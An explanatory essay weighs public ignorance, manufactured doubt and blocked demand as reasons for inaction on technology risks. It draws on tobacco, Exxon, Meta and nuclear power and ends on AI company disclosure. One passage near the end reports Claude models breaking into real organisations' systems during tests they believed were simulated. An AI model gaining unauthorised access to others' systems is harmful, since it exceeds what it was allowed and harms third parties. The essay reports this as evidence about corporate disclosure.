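# Public ignorance or manufactured confusion: why societies fail to act on technology risks, and who shapes what people believe about AI dangers

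## The competing explanations and how to test them

Societies sometimes go years without binding rules for a dangerous technology after informed people have identified the danger. This happened with cigarettes, fossil fuels and social media, and it may be happening with artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers and some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems warn of harms ranging from fraud and cyberattacks to a loss of human control over the technology, but many countries have few binding rules that address these harms. Here, "inaction" means the absence or long delay of binding rules.

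There are three competing explanations for why societies fail to act on technology risks. The public-ignorance explanation is that most people do not know about, understand or care about the danger, and politicians follow them. The manufactured-confusion explanation is that interested parties, usually companies, withhold facts or make settled facts look doubtful. The blocked-demand explanation is that the public already wants action, but organised interests or political institutions prevent it. Better teaching would help if the problem is ignorance, but it would do little if the public already understands the danger and action keeps being blocked.

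### An uninformed or mistaken public

The simplest explanation of public ignorance is the deficit model, which assumes that people reject expert advice because they lack information and would accept it if they had more. Scholars of science communication mostly use the term as a criticism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a research and careers organisation, Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research centre CNRS, pointed out that people who hesitate over vaccines or believe in conspiracy theories have already heard the correct version somewhere and rejected it. He also described laboratory work in which people gave up a confident wrong answer to a logic puzzle once somebody showed them a good argument. The deficit model may therefore hold where a short demonstration settles the matter and nobody minds the answer, but few disputes about technology meet those conditions.

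A stronger account starts from the cost of learning. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argued that most citizens act rationally when they stay uninformed about politics, a condition that economists call rational ignorance. An hour spent studying the parties' policies pays off for a voter only if

p × B > C

where B is what the voter would gain if the better party won, p is the probability that a single vote decides the election, and C is the cost of the hour. Suppose B is $5,000, p is one in ten million and C is $20. The expected gain is then a twentieth of a cent, and the cost is forty thousand times larger. B would have to reach $200 million before the hour paid for itself, and even that assumes that the reading changes the vote.

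Downs allowed for "free" information, which people pick up from conversation or the radio on the way to work. He also listed people who have reason to learn more: those who enjoy it, expect a very close election, or want to sway other voters, and lobbyists. Everyone else does best to leave the effort to others. If most voters were well informed, the government would have to serve their interests, and even voters who had read nothing would benefit. If most are uninformed, one person's study changes nothing. Downs concluded that a well-informed electorate is in everybody's interest, but that nobody has sufficient reason to help produce one.

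Ignorance of this kind may do little damage if voters' errors cancel out. If some voters overrate a danger and others underrate it equally, the average voter is right, and politicians who court the average voter will adopt sensible rules. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay for Cato Unbound, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the public's errors lean the same way and so do not cancel out. He compared the public's answers with those of professional economists in the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy. Of the non-economists, 47% called "too many immigrants" a major reason why the economy was not doing better, while 80% of the economists said it was no reason at all. Adjusting for income, job security, gender and race only mildly reduced the general gap between the two groups.

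Caplan thinks rational ignorance cannot explain why many voters are confident and get angry when contradicted, because an ignorant person ought to be agnostic. He attributes their confidence to how little their political errors harm them personally. Someone who underrates the harm of heavy drinking may ruin their life, but someone with a false belief about immigration suffers nothing from it personally and may find it satisfying, so they have little reason to check it.

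This argument may not carry over fully to dangerous technologies. Caplan measures public error against expert opinion, which works only where experts broadly agree. The laypeople in his survey were also more suspicious of business and more pessimistic about the future than the economists were, and an electorate with those biases should demand too many rules. Caplan does mention evidence of systematic public error about toxicology and cancer, which are closer to the subject. But to explain inaction by voter error, one has to show that the public is too complacent about the particular danger.

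One of Caplan's premises also weakens Downs's argument. Caplan says voters mostly support what they believe is best for society, whatever their own material interests. Suppose the voter in the example above values a stranger's dollar at a thousandth of their own. If 100 million other people would each gain $5,000 from the better party, B rises by $500 million and the expected gain from the vote rises to about $50. That is more than the hour costs, if the hour changes the vote. So for a danger that threatens everyone, the case for rational ignorance holds only if voters care almost nothing for strangers or never think about voting in this way.

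### Confusion that somebody makes

The historian of science Robert Proctor coined the word agnotology for the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance. He set out the idea in *Agnotology in Action*, a dialogue with Peter Galison, a historian of physics who works on government secrecy. Proctor claims that people produce some ignorance, and that researchers can study their methods as they would any other industry's. Historians had long treated ignorance as simply what people did not yet know.

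He describes one method at most length, which is calling for more research. Without denying damaging evidence about its product, a company can say that the question remains open, pay for further studies, and present itself as a friend of science. Critics must then argue that enough is already known, which makes them sound hostile to inquiry. The company can also raise the standard of proof until no finding could meet it, for instance by treating every exception as a refutation, as if a smoker who lives to 100 showed that smoking does not cause cancer.

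Journalists can amplify the effect by giving each "side" equal time, as news reports often did on climate change. Galison recalls a 2004 study in which the historian Naomi Oreskes examined nearly a thousand abstracts of scientific papers on the subject. Three-quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted that humans were causing climate change, and none disagreed.

Oreskes and Erik Conway, also a historian, extended the argument from one industry to several in their book *Merchants of Doubt*. As Galison summarises it, the techniques that had protected cigarettes reappeared in the climate change dispute, along with the same public relations firms and many of the same prominent scientists. This continuity is good evidence of intent but weaker evidence of success, since companies can keep paying for a technique that does not work.

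"Confusion" covers four different acts here, and an investigator needs different evidence for each.

To prove that someone lied, one must show that they believed their claim was false. Galison and Proctor disagree about what people believed even in a case where the record is unusually good. In a 2005 trial over the teaching of "intelligent design" in Dover, Pennsylvania, its defenders insisted that it was independent of creationism. The philosopher Barbara Forrest showed the court that their textbook was a creationist manuscript with the key words replaced. Proctor still thinks most creationists are sincere. Galison is less sure, and would rather examine the structure of the argument ("there is always doubt, so we cannot act") than guess what its advocates privately think.

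Withholding means keeping back information that others would need to judge a danger. An organisation can do this without saying anything false. Galison remembers reading in 1977 about a Polish censor who defected to Sweden with the manual that told censors what to suppress, including disasters, toxic hazards and production shortfalls. Outsiders can seldom detect withholding from what an organisation publishes, so they need a leak, a court order or a disclosure law.

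Selective sharing means publicising only the true findings that favour one side. Downs described it in 1957, writing that persuaders "provide only those facts which are favorable" to their cause and can sway uncertain people even if no false data exist. Fact-checking each statement would not reveal the bias, which appears only when someone compares what the persuaders published with everything they knew. Downs's reasoning also applies to campaign groups that play up a danger and to companies whose reputations rest on their warnings, because they have the same incentive as companies that play a danger down.

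Drowning out means surrounding an important finding with so much other material that people lose sight of it. The material may be accurate and even excellent, like the thousands of papers on other subjects that cigarette makers funded. Galison gives the smaller example of a speaker who lists twelve causes of lung cancer besides smoking without giving the proportions, when smoking causes about 90% of cases. The speaker says nothing untrue but leaves the audience knowing less. According to Proctor, the bias lies in the choice of what to study, so a reader can't see it in a single paper and has to look at the whole body of funded work.

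### Demand that never becomes law

The economist Mancur Olson explained why a large majority can lose to a small group even when nobody is ignorant or deceived. His dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), which restates his 1965 work, starts from the observation that a shared interest gives no individual a reason to act on it. A farmer benefits from a tariff on foreign crops whether or not they paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for it. Olson compared groups of two, ten and a million identical members, in which each member receives a half, a tenth or a millionth of what their own effort achieves.

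For example, suppose a safety rule would cost an industry of two equal firms $100 million and bring $200 each to a million people. Each firm would save $50 million if the rule failed, so each has reason to pay for lobbying even if the other doesn't, and the two can easily agree on how to split the expense. The million people together would gain twice what the firms would lose. But a person who gives $50 to a campaign for the rule gets back only a millionth of what the money achieves, and so will probably keep the $50.

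Large groups do organise when they can offer selective incentives, Olson's term for rewards that go only to people who contribute or penalties that fall only on people who don't. A union may make membership a condition of the job, and a medical association may offer its members journals and referrals. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed have nothing comparable, and Olson noted that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for them. People who might suffer from a new technology are in much the same position, while the firms that build it tend to be few.

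From this we can predict who will lobby, but not who will win, since a million people still outvote two firms. Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, argues that the outcome depends on salience, meaning how much weight an issue carries in people's attention and votes, as distinct from what they think of it. He studied the rules for hostile company takeovers in Europe and Japan and found that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (Culpepper 2010, "Business Power and Democratic Politics"). Takeover rules affect jobs and whole companies, but the public rarely follows them, so managers largely got the rules they wanted. The book containing that chapter, *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, attributes the managers' influence to lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, and explicitly not to campaign donations.

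Public attention can quickly shift the balance of influence. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), drawing on Culpepper's book, recounts that conflicts of interest at accounting firms were a technical subject until the scandal at the energy company Enron, after which quiet methods of influence largely stopped working. Culpepper gave an older example in an interview with Gultasli, *Populism Is Democracy’s Way of the People Telling Elites to ‘Listen Harder’*. Between 1880 and 1900, American legislators proposed around 200 laws to improve food hygiene, all of which failed. In 1906, Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the meatpacking industry, and national regulation followed. Culpepper compares AI to food before 1906, saying that large majorities favour some form of regulation but meaningful regulation has not emerged.

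Public attention has limits as a remedy. Culpepper regards scandals as temporary interruptions of a general pattern of business dominance, and he finds that they have less effect once an issue has split the parties. Republicans and Democrats held similar views on climate change in the early 1990s, but by 2015 they reacted very differently to scandals about the oil company ExxonMobil. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper added that the public can discipline policy on only a few subjects at a time because its attention is finite, and that news coverage offsets business's advantage only when people receive the same news.

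People can also change how salient an issue is. Glenn Morgan and Christian Ibsen, in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a set of studies that build on Culpepper, conclude that people make policy areas salient or obscure and that none is so by nature. Bonardi and Keim (2005), in *Corporate political strategies for widely salient issues*, had already discussed how firms can keep an issue from catching the public's attention. If a company succeeds in this, public opinion stays the same. Surveys would still show majorities for regulation, but few of those people would base their vote on the issue.

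### How easily people are fooled

The main objection to the manufactured-confusion explanation is that audiences are hard to fool. Hugo Mercier told 80,000 Hours that communication survives in a species only if receivers benefit from it on average, because receivers who lost by listening would evolve to stop. Humans listen to one another far more than other apes do, so he argues that they must have good ways of checking what they hear, which he calls "open vigilance". His book *Not Born Yesterday* argues that mass persuasion by politicians, advertisers or preachers almost never changes opinion much. He also told Freethink, in *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation*, that 80 to 90% of the misinformation online is consumed by committed supporters of one political side, who had already made up their minds.

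The evolutionary step is the weaker part of this argument. A critical review of the book on the site Traditions of Conflict observes that humans did not evolve among competing strangers with mass media, so the failures of modern propaganda are weak evidence of how our defences evolved. But the objection can still rest on those failures without the evolutionary step.

The philosopher Daniel Williams focuses on the demand for false beliefs. People want to hold some beliefs because the beliefs comfort them or please their friends, but nobody can simply decide to believe something. People need reasons that look like evidence. *The marketplace of rationalizations* (Williams, 2022) argues that when many people want the same belief, a market forms in which pundits and media outlets compete to supply those reasons in return for money and status. Williams calls the paper speculative and leaves the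 testing to others. In a shorter piece for LSE, *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding* (2022), he adds that people are vigilant only when they are trying to be accurate. If Williams is right, a company that casts doubt on a danger is often giving people reasons to believe what they already want to believe, and the public shares some of the blame.

Defenders of the manufactured-confusion explanation can reply that confusion need only delay action. If a new rule would ban a product that earns a company $1 billion a year, the company gains $1 billion from each year of delay, even if nobody believes its arguments in the end. It only has to keep the question open. Mercier's own findings support this reply, because he thinks that people's usual mistake is to reject accurate information, and a public that distrusts warnings helps an industry that wants to prevent action.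 The audience the company needs to confuse may also be small, since a few judges or committee members can hold up a rule. Proctor names litigation and legislation alongside public opinion as the fronts on which cigarette makers fought. Williams's theory also allows that the suppliers of arguments matter, since people who would like to disbelieve a danger might not manage it unless someone gives them respectable reasons.

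If any delay by any route counts as a success for the campaign, almost no evidence could refute the manufactured-confusion explanation. Besides showing that inaction followed a campaign, a fair test should show that officials relied on the disputed claims when they postponed a rule, or that action came sooner where there was no campaign.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most clearly in what one should expect to find in four places.

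| Explanation | Public knowledge | Public demand for rules | Effect of new information | Effect of industry spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ignorance | Low, or wrong in a consistent direction | Weak | Demand rises if the deficit model holds; little change if people have no reason to look or prefer their error | Small, because rules would be missing anyway |
| Manufactured confusion | Well behind what experts and companies know | Weaker than the settled facts would support | Demand rises when hidden facts or the campaign itself come to light | Money for messages and research increases doubt and delay |
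| Blocked demand | Sufficient | Strong in surveys, though often low in salience | Opinion barely moves; rules follow if a scandal raises salience | Money for lobbying and elections changes laws without changing opinion |

Low public knowledge fits both ignorance and confusion, so a single survey cannot separate them without evidence of what happened before and after a disclosure. Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. When Proctor asks his students whether they are convinced that smoking is the leading cause of lung cancer, about two-thirds say yes. More of them agree that smoking causes cancer, and still more have heard that it does. A survey that measures only what people have heard will overstate what they believe. Companies spend most when they fear a rule, so heavy spending may accompany strong public demand without having influenced the result.

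The explanations can also all be true at once. Downs combined all three in one article. He argued that because voters have little reason to inform themselves, people who can afford to supply selected facts gain more influence than their own votes would give them, and a government that wants to be re-elected has to listen to these people. He considered lobbying a rational response to costly information. Caplan's position is mixed as well. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, presented his book as an argument that voters share the blame for bad policy with special interests. For any given danger, the useful question is how much each cause contributed, and at what stage.

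When the science is genuinely uncertain, inaction may not require any of the three explanations. If informed people disagree about whether a danger exists or how large it is, legislators may wait because they do not know what to do, and a company that says the evidence is incomplete may be right. Oreskes discussed this difficulty on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the technology industry. The episode presents telling genuine uncertainty from manufactured doubt as an urgent skill now that AI is changing so fast. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the doubter's private findings match their public statements. Another is to ask whether the doubter can name a result that would satisfy them, since the cigarette makers Proctor describes kept asking for more research, and no result would have been enough. A legislature may still choose to act before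 the evidence settles, especially where the harm would be permanent, but waiting under such uncertainty is not by itself a sign that anyone has been fooled or overruled.

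## What company archives show about tobacco, oil and social media

Researchers need a company's internal files to compare its private findings with its public statements. Cigarette companies' files became available through leaks and lawsuits. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Lawsuits by American states then produced millions more through discovery, the pretrial procedure that lets each side demand relevant documents from the other. The university now keeps the papers in a searchable archive. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the first research on such documents to 1995 and credits it with changing the approach to tobacco control, where officials had often treated the companies as partners.

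Company files are good evidence of what people knew and intended, but poor evidence of what a company achieved, since staff may exaggerate their success. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) gives an example from lawsuits by American school districts. TikTok sponsored the National PTA, an association of parents and teachers, and TikTok officials allegedly boasted that the PTA would "do whatever we want". The boast is evidence of what TikTok wanted from the sponsorship, but only the PTA's later actions could show whether TikTok got it. Similarly, only polls can show whether a campaign changed public belief.

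### Cigarettes

Two American surgeons published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950. The cigarette companies organised a joint response only in December 1953, after researchers reported that cigarette tar painted on mice caused tumours. That month the heads of the largest companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that they would do better to support science than to shun it. In January 1954 they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in advertisements in more than 400 newspapers and promised to cooperate with public health officials.

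A few months later the committee sent a pamphlet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, to nearly 200,000 people, most of them doctors. It mostly quoted scientists who doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. Some scientists did doubt it in 1954, so this was selective sharing more than lying. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Galison and Proctor put its spending up to the 1990s at $450 million, which supported more than 7,000 papers and at least ten future Nobel laureates. The council let its scientists publish whatever they found, but it favoured subjects like genetics and virology that could not implicate cigarettes. In private, people in the industry called the council a "front" and a "shield".

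Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) opens with the best-known document in the archive, a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo containing the line "Doubt is our product". The line is a very clear statement of intent, but the memo's author went on to explain that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The company evidently thought most people had already heard the facts and believed them.

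In 1954, about 90% of Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 41% told the polling firm Gallup that they thought it did. That figure was still about 44% in 1958, but it had reached 78% by 1968, four years after the US Surgeon General's report on smoking made headlines. These polls suggest that the public-ignorance explanation is only partly right, because most Americans in the 1950s had heard the warning but did not yet believe it.

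It is harder to say how much of that disbelief the companies caused. Belief barely moved during the campaign's first years and rose quickly once an official body gave a verdict. This is consistent with manufactured doubt holding belief back, but also with people sensibly waiting for an authority, or with smokers not wanting to believe bad news about a habit they enjoyed. The doctors who received the pamphlet were the campaign's first target, and their response is some evidence against a large effect. Smith (2008), in *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*, reviewed 57 papers from 1949 to 1984 and found that many physicians were questioning the safety of tobacco by the 1950s. Over the following decades, doctors gave up smoking in large numbers.

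Disbelief cannot explain much of the later inaction. Congress required a mild warning on packets in 1965 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1970, but the US Food and Drug Administration gained authority over cigarettes only in 2009, about forty years after a large majority had accepted the link with cancer. The files point to a different method in this period. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a large British-based company, whose planners knew that voluntary agreements on labels and marketing did not work. The companies promoted these agreements anyway, to head off binding rules and keep their access to governments. This is closer to the blocked-demand explanation, although the document does not show how strongly the public wanted stricter rules.

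### "Everyone knew, but nobody had proof"

When sick smokers sued, what the public had known became a legal question. In 1984 the industry's law firms formed a Special Trial Issues Committee to prepare arguments about what the companies and the public had known, and they planned to use historians as expert witnesses. Proctor's *Everyone knew but no one had proof* examines the testimony such historians gave in American courts between 1990 and 2002. The historians argued that everyone had always known cigarettes were harmful, so smokers had only themselves to blame. They also argued that doctors had honest doubts long after the 1950s, so the companies had acted responsibly when they said the harm was unproven.

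These claims could both be true, since a popular belief can be right before anyone has proved it, but they are awkward to hold together. If the evidence left doctors room for honest doubt, it left at least as much for a smoker who read the companies' advertisements, and that smoker did not know smoking was dangerous. The companies relied more on the first claim as the second became untenable. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* describes this shift in Florida, where the state's supreme court dissolved a class action in 2006 and left potentially 9,000 smokers' cases for separate trials. Defence lawyers there had largely replaced "scientific controversy" with "everybody knew".

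The historians' evidence was mostly about how much the press had written on smoking, which shows only what people had heard. Proctor is not neutral, since he testifies against the companies, but the polls support him on the main point. In 1954, more than half of those who had heard the warning were not convinced. Many of his opponents had an interest too. According to an account on the History News Network, Philip Morris recruited scientists and historians through its Project Cosmic programme from 1987 to 1993, and one Yale historian had received about $220,000 from it by 1991. None of the resulting publications acknowledged the money.

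Even people who believe the warning may not know enough to judge their own risk. *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking*, which draws on three national samples of American adults, points out that someone can accept that smoking causes a disease and still underestimate how much it raises the risk. South Korea's Supreme Court accepted the "everybody knew" argument based on decades of newspaper reports. *Epidemiological evidence in law* objects that long-term smokers often start as children and may find it very hard to stop by the time they understand the danger.

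The US government won its own case in 2006, when Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public for decades and ordered them to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared in November 2017 (*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*), 64 years after the Plaza Hotel meeting.

### Exxon's scientists and Exxon's advertisements

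In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard, analyzed 187 of the oil company's documents from 1977 to 2014. These included internal papers, peer-reviewed articles by company scientists, and "advertorials", paid advertisements in the *New York Times* written in the style of opinion pieces. They coded each document's position on whether climate change was real and human-caused, allowing for doubts that were reasonable at the time.

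| Type of document | Share acknowledging that climate change is real and human-caused |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 83% |
| Internal documents | 80% |
| Advertorials | 12% |

In 81% of the advertorials, the company expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that it had misled the public.

ExxonMobil published a formal criticism in the same journal in 2020, written by Vijay Swarup, one of its vice-presidents. His main objection was that the study had treated two companies as one. Until Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, Exxon did most of the climate research and Mobil bought the advertorials, so a gap between the research and the advertorials need not mean that either company contradicted its own scientists. This is a serious objection for the years before the merger, but it doesn't apply to the advertisements ExxonMobil ran afterward. Supran and Oreskes replied by analysing a much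 larger set of advertisements and treating the companies separately. They concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf later compared the projections that company scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023) found that 63 to 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the test. The average projection was 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists had forecast. ExxonMobil maintains that its understanding developed along with that of the wider scientific community.

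That reply is largely true. Exxon's scientists published dozens of papers, and academics were publishing equally good forecasts, so a politician who wanted the facts in 1990 could have had them without seeing Exxon's files. This weakens the claim in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), which lists Exxon among companies that chose not to disclose what they found. The stronger charge is that the company paid for newspaper advertisements raising doubts that its own experts mostly did not share. Neither study measured whether readers believed the advertisements or whether any official relied on them. Cases like this one have nonetheless shaped advice on AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on consumer products and energy to argue that outsiders should be able to verify companies'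 safety claims.

### Meta's research on its users

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, leaked many of the company's internal documents. On one slide, company researchers had written that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta answered that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Both sides quoted the survey selectively, and it relied on teenagers' own judgments of how Instagram affected them, which may be wrong.

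Experiments provide better evidence, and Meta ran one in 2020 called Project Mercury. Its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. According to the school districts' lawyers, these people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and Meta then cancelled further work instead of publishing the results. One employee allegedly worried that not publishing would make Meta look like tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad" and keeping it to themselves. Meta told reporters it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

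Meta has a point about the method. People who give up Facebook for a study know they have done so, and if they have read that it is bad for them, they may report feeling better. But as Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue, harms that build up over years may not disappear in a short break, so such experiments can also understate the damage. Economists had already published a similar experiment in early 2020, in which people who left Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier, so specialists would have learned little from Project Mercury. It might have mattered more to Congress. The lawyers allege that Meta told legislators it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, though a result about Facebook users in general does not directly contradict that.

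Another allegation is a clear example of selective sharing. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) reports that Meta's researchers found "mild" problematic use among 55% of Facebook users and "severe" problems among 3.1%. The company allegedly published only the second figure and described it as an upper bound. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly said that 3% of billions is still millions of people. If Facebook had three billion users, 3.1% would be 93 million.

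More files came out in October 2026, after a judge rejected Meta's claim that they were confidential legal advice. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for declining mental health among young people. O'Connor (2026), in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, adds that company lawyers were stopping internal studies of teenagers, and that one frustrated researcher asked whether they would approve a study with questions only about positive outcomes. Cailin O'Connor is a philosopher of science and a long-standing critic of the industry, and other academics have complained to her that the tobacco comparison is unfair. In Meta's favour, scientists still disagree about how much social media harms the average teenager, whereas they had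 strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused cancer.

Meta's influence on outside research may make that disagreement harder to settle. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), which O'Connor co-wrote, finds that half of the social media research in top journals has industry ties through funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those papers do not disclose them. Papers with such ties pay less attention to the effects of platform-wide features. Companies may prefer to fund people who already study other topics, as the cigarette makers did, so the pattern does not imply that anyone altered a result.

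### What the courts decided in 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her. The judge refused in June to set the verdict aside, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled after Meta, TikTok and YouTube had done so. Thousands of similar suits are pending, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

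The largest settlement came in August, when Meta agreed to pay nearly all the US states and territories up to $18 billion over ten years. It also agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, and to stop showing them like counts. ABC News reports in *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) that Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the agreement does not establish what Meta knew or caused. New Mexico did not join the settlement and sued separately. A judge there found that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay $567 million. Meta said it would appeal.

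New Mexico also won the biggest penalty, $25 billion in October, but that case was about privacy. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that jurors found over 43 million violations of consumer protection law in the company's statements about personal data, and that the judge called the deception intentional. The jurors rejected a separate claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content. Meta argued that the state had not proved anyone was harmed, and it plans to appeal this judgment too.

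These cases give some evidence that companies intended to confuse the public, but very little evidence of what effect this had. The Los Angeles verdict concerns harm to one person, and the privacy judgment concerns what Facebook told its users. Neither establishes that Meta's secrecy kept the public complacent or delayed a law. Many legislators already supported one. In July 2024, nearly three years after Haugen's leak, the US Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, but the House of Representatives let it lapse without a vote. That looks more like blocked demand for a law than public confusion. Lawsuits eventually forced changes to the product.

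### Nuclear power

Officials and industry played down the danger of nuclear power, and the public grew more afraid anyway. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors. In the mid-1960s its experts revised an older study of the worst possible reactor accident and estimated that it could kill as many as 45,000 people. The commission did not release the work until 1973. In 1975 a government-funded safety study compared the risk of dying in a reactor accident with the risk of being hit by a meteorite.

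Reassurance about nuclear power failed. In surveys from the late 1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth. Experts ranked smoking second, students ranked it third, and League members ranked it fourth. American utilities then ordered no new reactors for about three decades, although high costs and slower growth in electricity demand explain much of that.

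So an industry can have money, official backing and hidden studies and still fail to persuade the public. The nuclear case also counts against a simple public-ignorance explanation, because the public was more alarmed than the experts. The outcome may have differed from tobacco's partly because of what people wanted to believe. Smokers who accepted the warning had to give up a daily pleasure, while people who feared reactors could go on using electricity from coal. Nuclear power also had organised opponents who publicised its dangers and selected facts no more neutrally than the industry did.

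### Whose files get opened

Nuclear power gets less attention in this literature than tobacco, perhaps because the literature grew out of lawsuits. Scholars work from company files released through lawsuits or leaks, and their conclusions change when new files turn up. For years they credited cigarette makers with inventing the methods they used in 1954. Then Cristin Kearns, a dentist, found sugar industry papers dating back to the 1940s. Sugar companies had set up a research foundation in 1943, and according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director in 1954. *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues that many of the methods attributed to tobacco companies came from the sugar industry.

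Even an open archive is incomplete. Plaintiffs' lawyers pick the most damaging lines, which is why Meta complains of "cherry-picked quotes". Readers need the surrounding documents to judge whether a remark reflected company policy or only one employee's view. Companies have also learned from what happened to the tobacco industry. O'Connor observes that they now rarely put explicit plans to interfere with science in writing. If lawyers stop a study before it starts, there will be no results to find, so a lack of incriminating documents doesn't show that a company was honest.

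The selection also distorts estimates of how well these campaigns work. Suppose 30 industries run doubt campaigns, the campaigns delay rules in only 10 cases, and people sue only those 10 industries because the long delay left so many victims. Every archive would then show a campaign followed by years of inaction, so the campaigns would seem to work every time, although two-thirds had failed. To find the real rate, a historian would need files from the other 20 industries and from some that never ran a campaign, but few people have had a reason to sue for those.

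## What AI companies disclose and what they hold back

Historians have no archive of AI companies' papers comparable to the tobacco files. The evidence comes from contracts, leaks, voluntary reports and a few outsiders whom the companies have given access. Even its makers can't fully explain why a large AI model gives a particular answer, because they don't write its rules by hand. They use a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. But a company does know how its models scored on internal safety tests and which incidents its staff recorded.

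Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting head of the White House science office, argues that companies blur the distinction between what nobody knows and what they choose not to publish. She calls this "algorithmic agnotology", after Proctor's term. According to *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message*, an online summary of her talk at a 2026 conference, companies appeal to the mystery of the AI "black box" even when they could answer the question from their own files. The summary's examples include unpublished research, the results of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and safety documents that appear only on the day a model goes on sale, too late for outsiders to object. *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, the Tech Policy Lab's announcement of a 2025 version of the talk, adds that companies present AI's limitations as mysterious when they are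 systemic.

Nelson is right that what no one knows and what companies withhold call for different remedies, since only research can fill the first gap and a disclosure rule could fill the second. Her charge that companies confuse the two on purpose is harder to establish. An engineer who says "we don't know why it did that" may be telling the truth or hiding something, and finding out would require internal documents like those that exposed the cigarette makers.

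Companies also leave some facts undisclosed because they haven't looked for them. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real computer systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff found them in August while collecting files for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

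For about seven months, the company held the record of a break-in without knowing about it. This left the public as uninformed as if the company had withheld the record, and the break-in was discovered only because the company was preparing to show its files to an outsider.

### Exit agreements and whistleblowers

The strongest evidence that an AI company tried to keep people quiet is a set of contracts OpenAI gave to departing employees. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that the company, which makes ChatGPT, had been asking them to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though his stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about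 the threat and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and carried Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the clause and told former employees it would not enforce their promises.

The contracts gave OpenAI a way to silence people, but they aren't evidence of what those people would have said, which may have been little.

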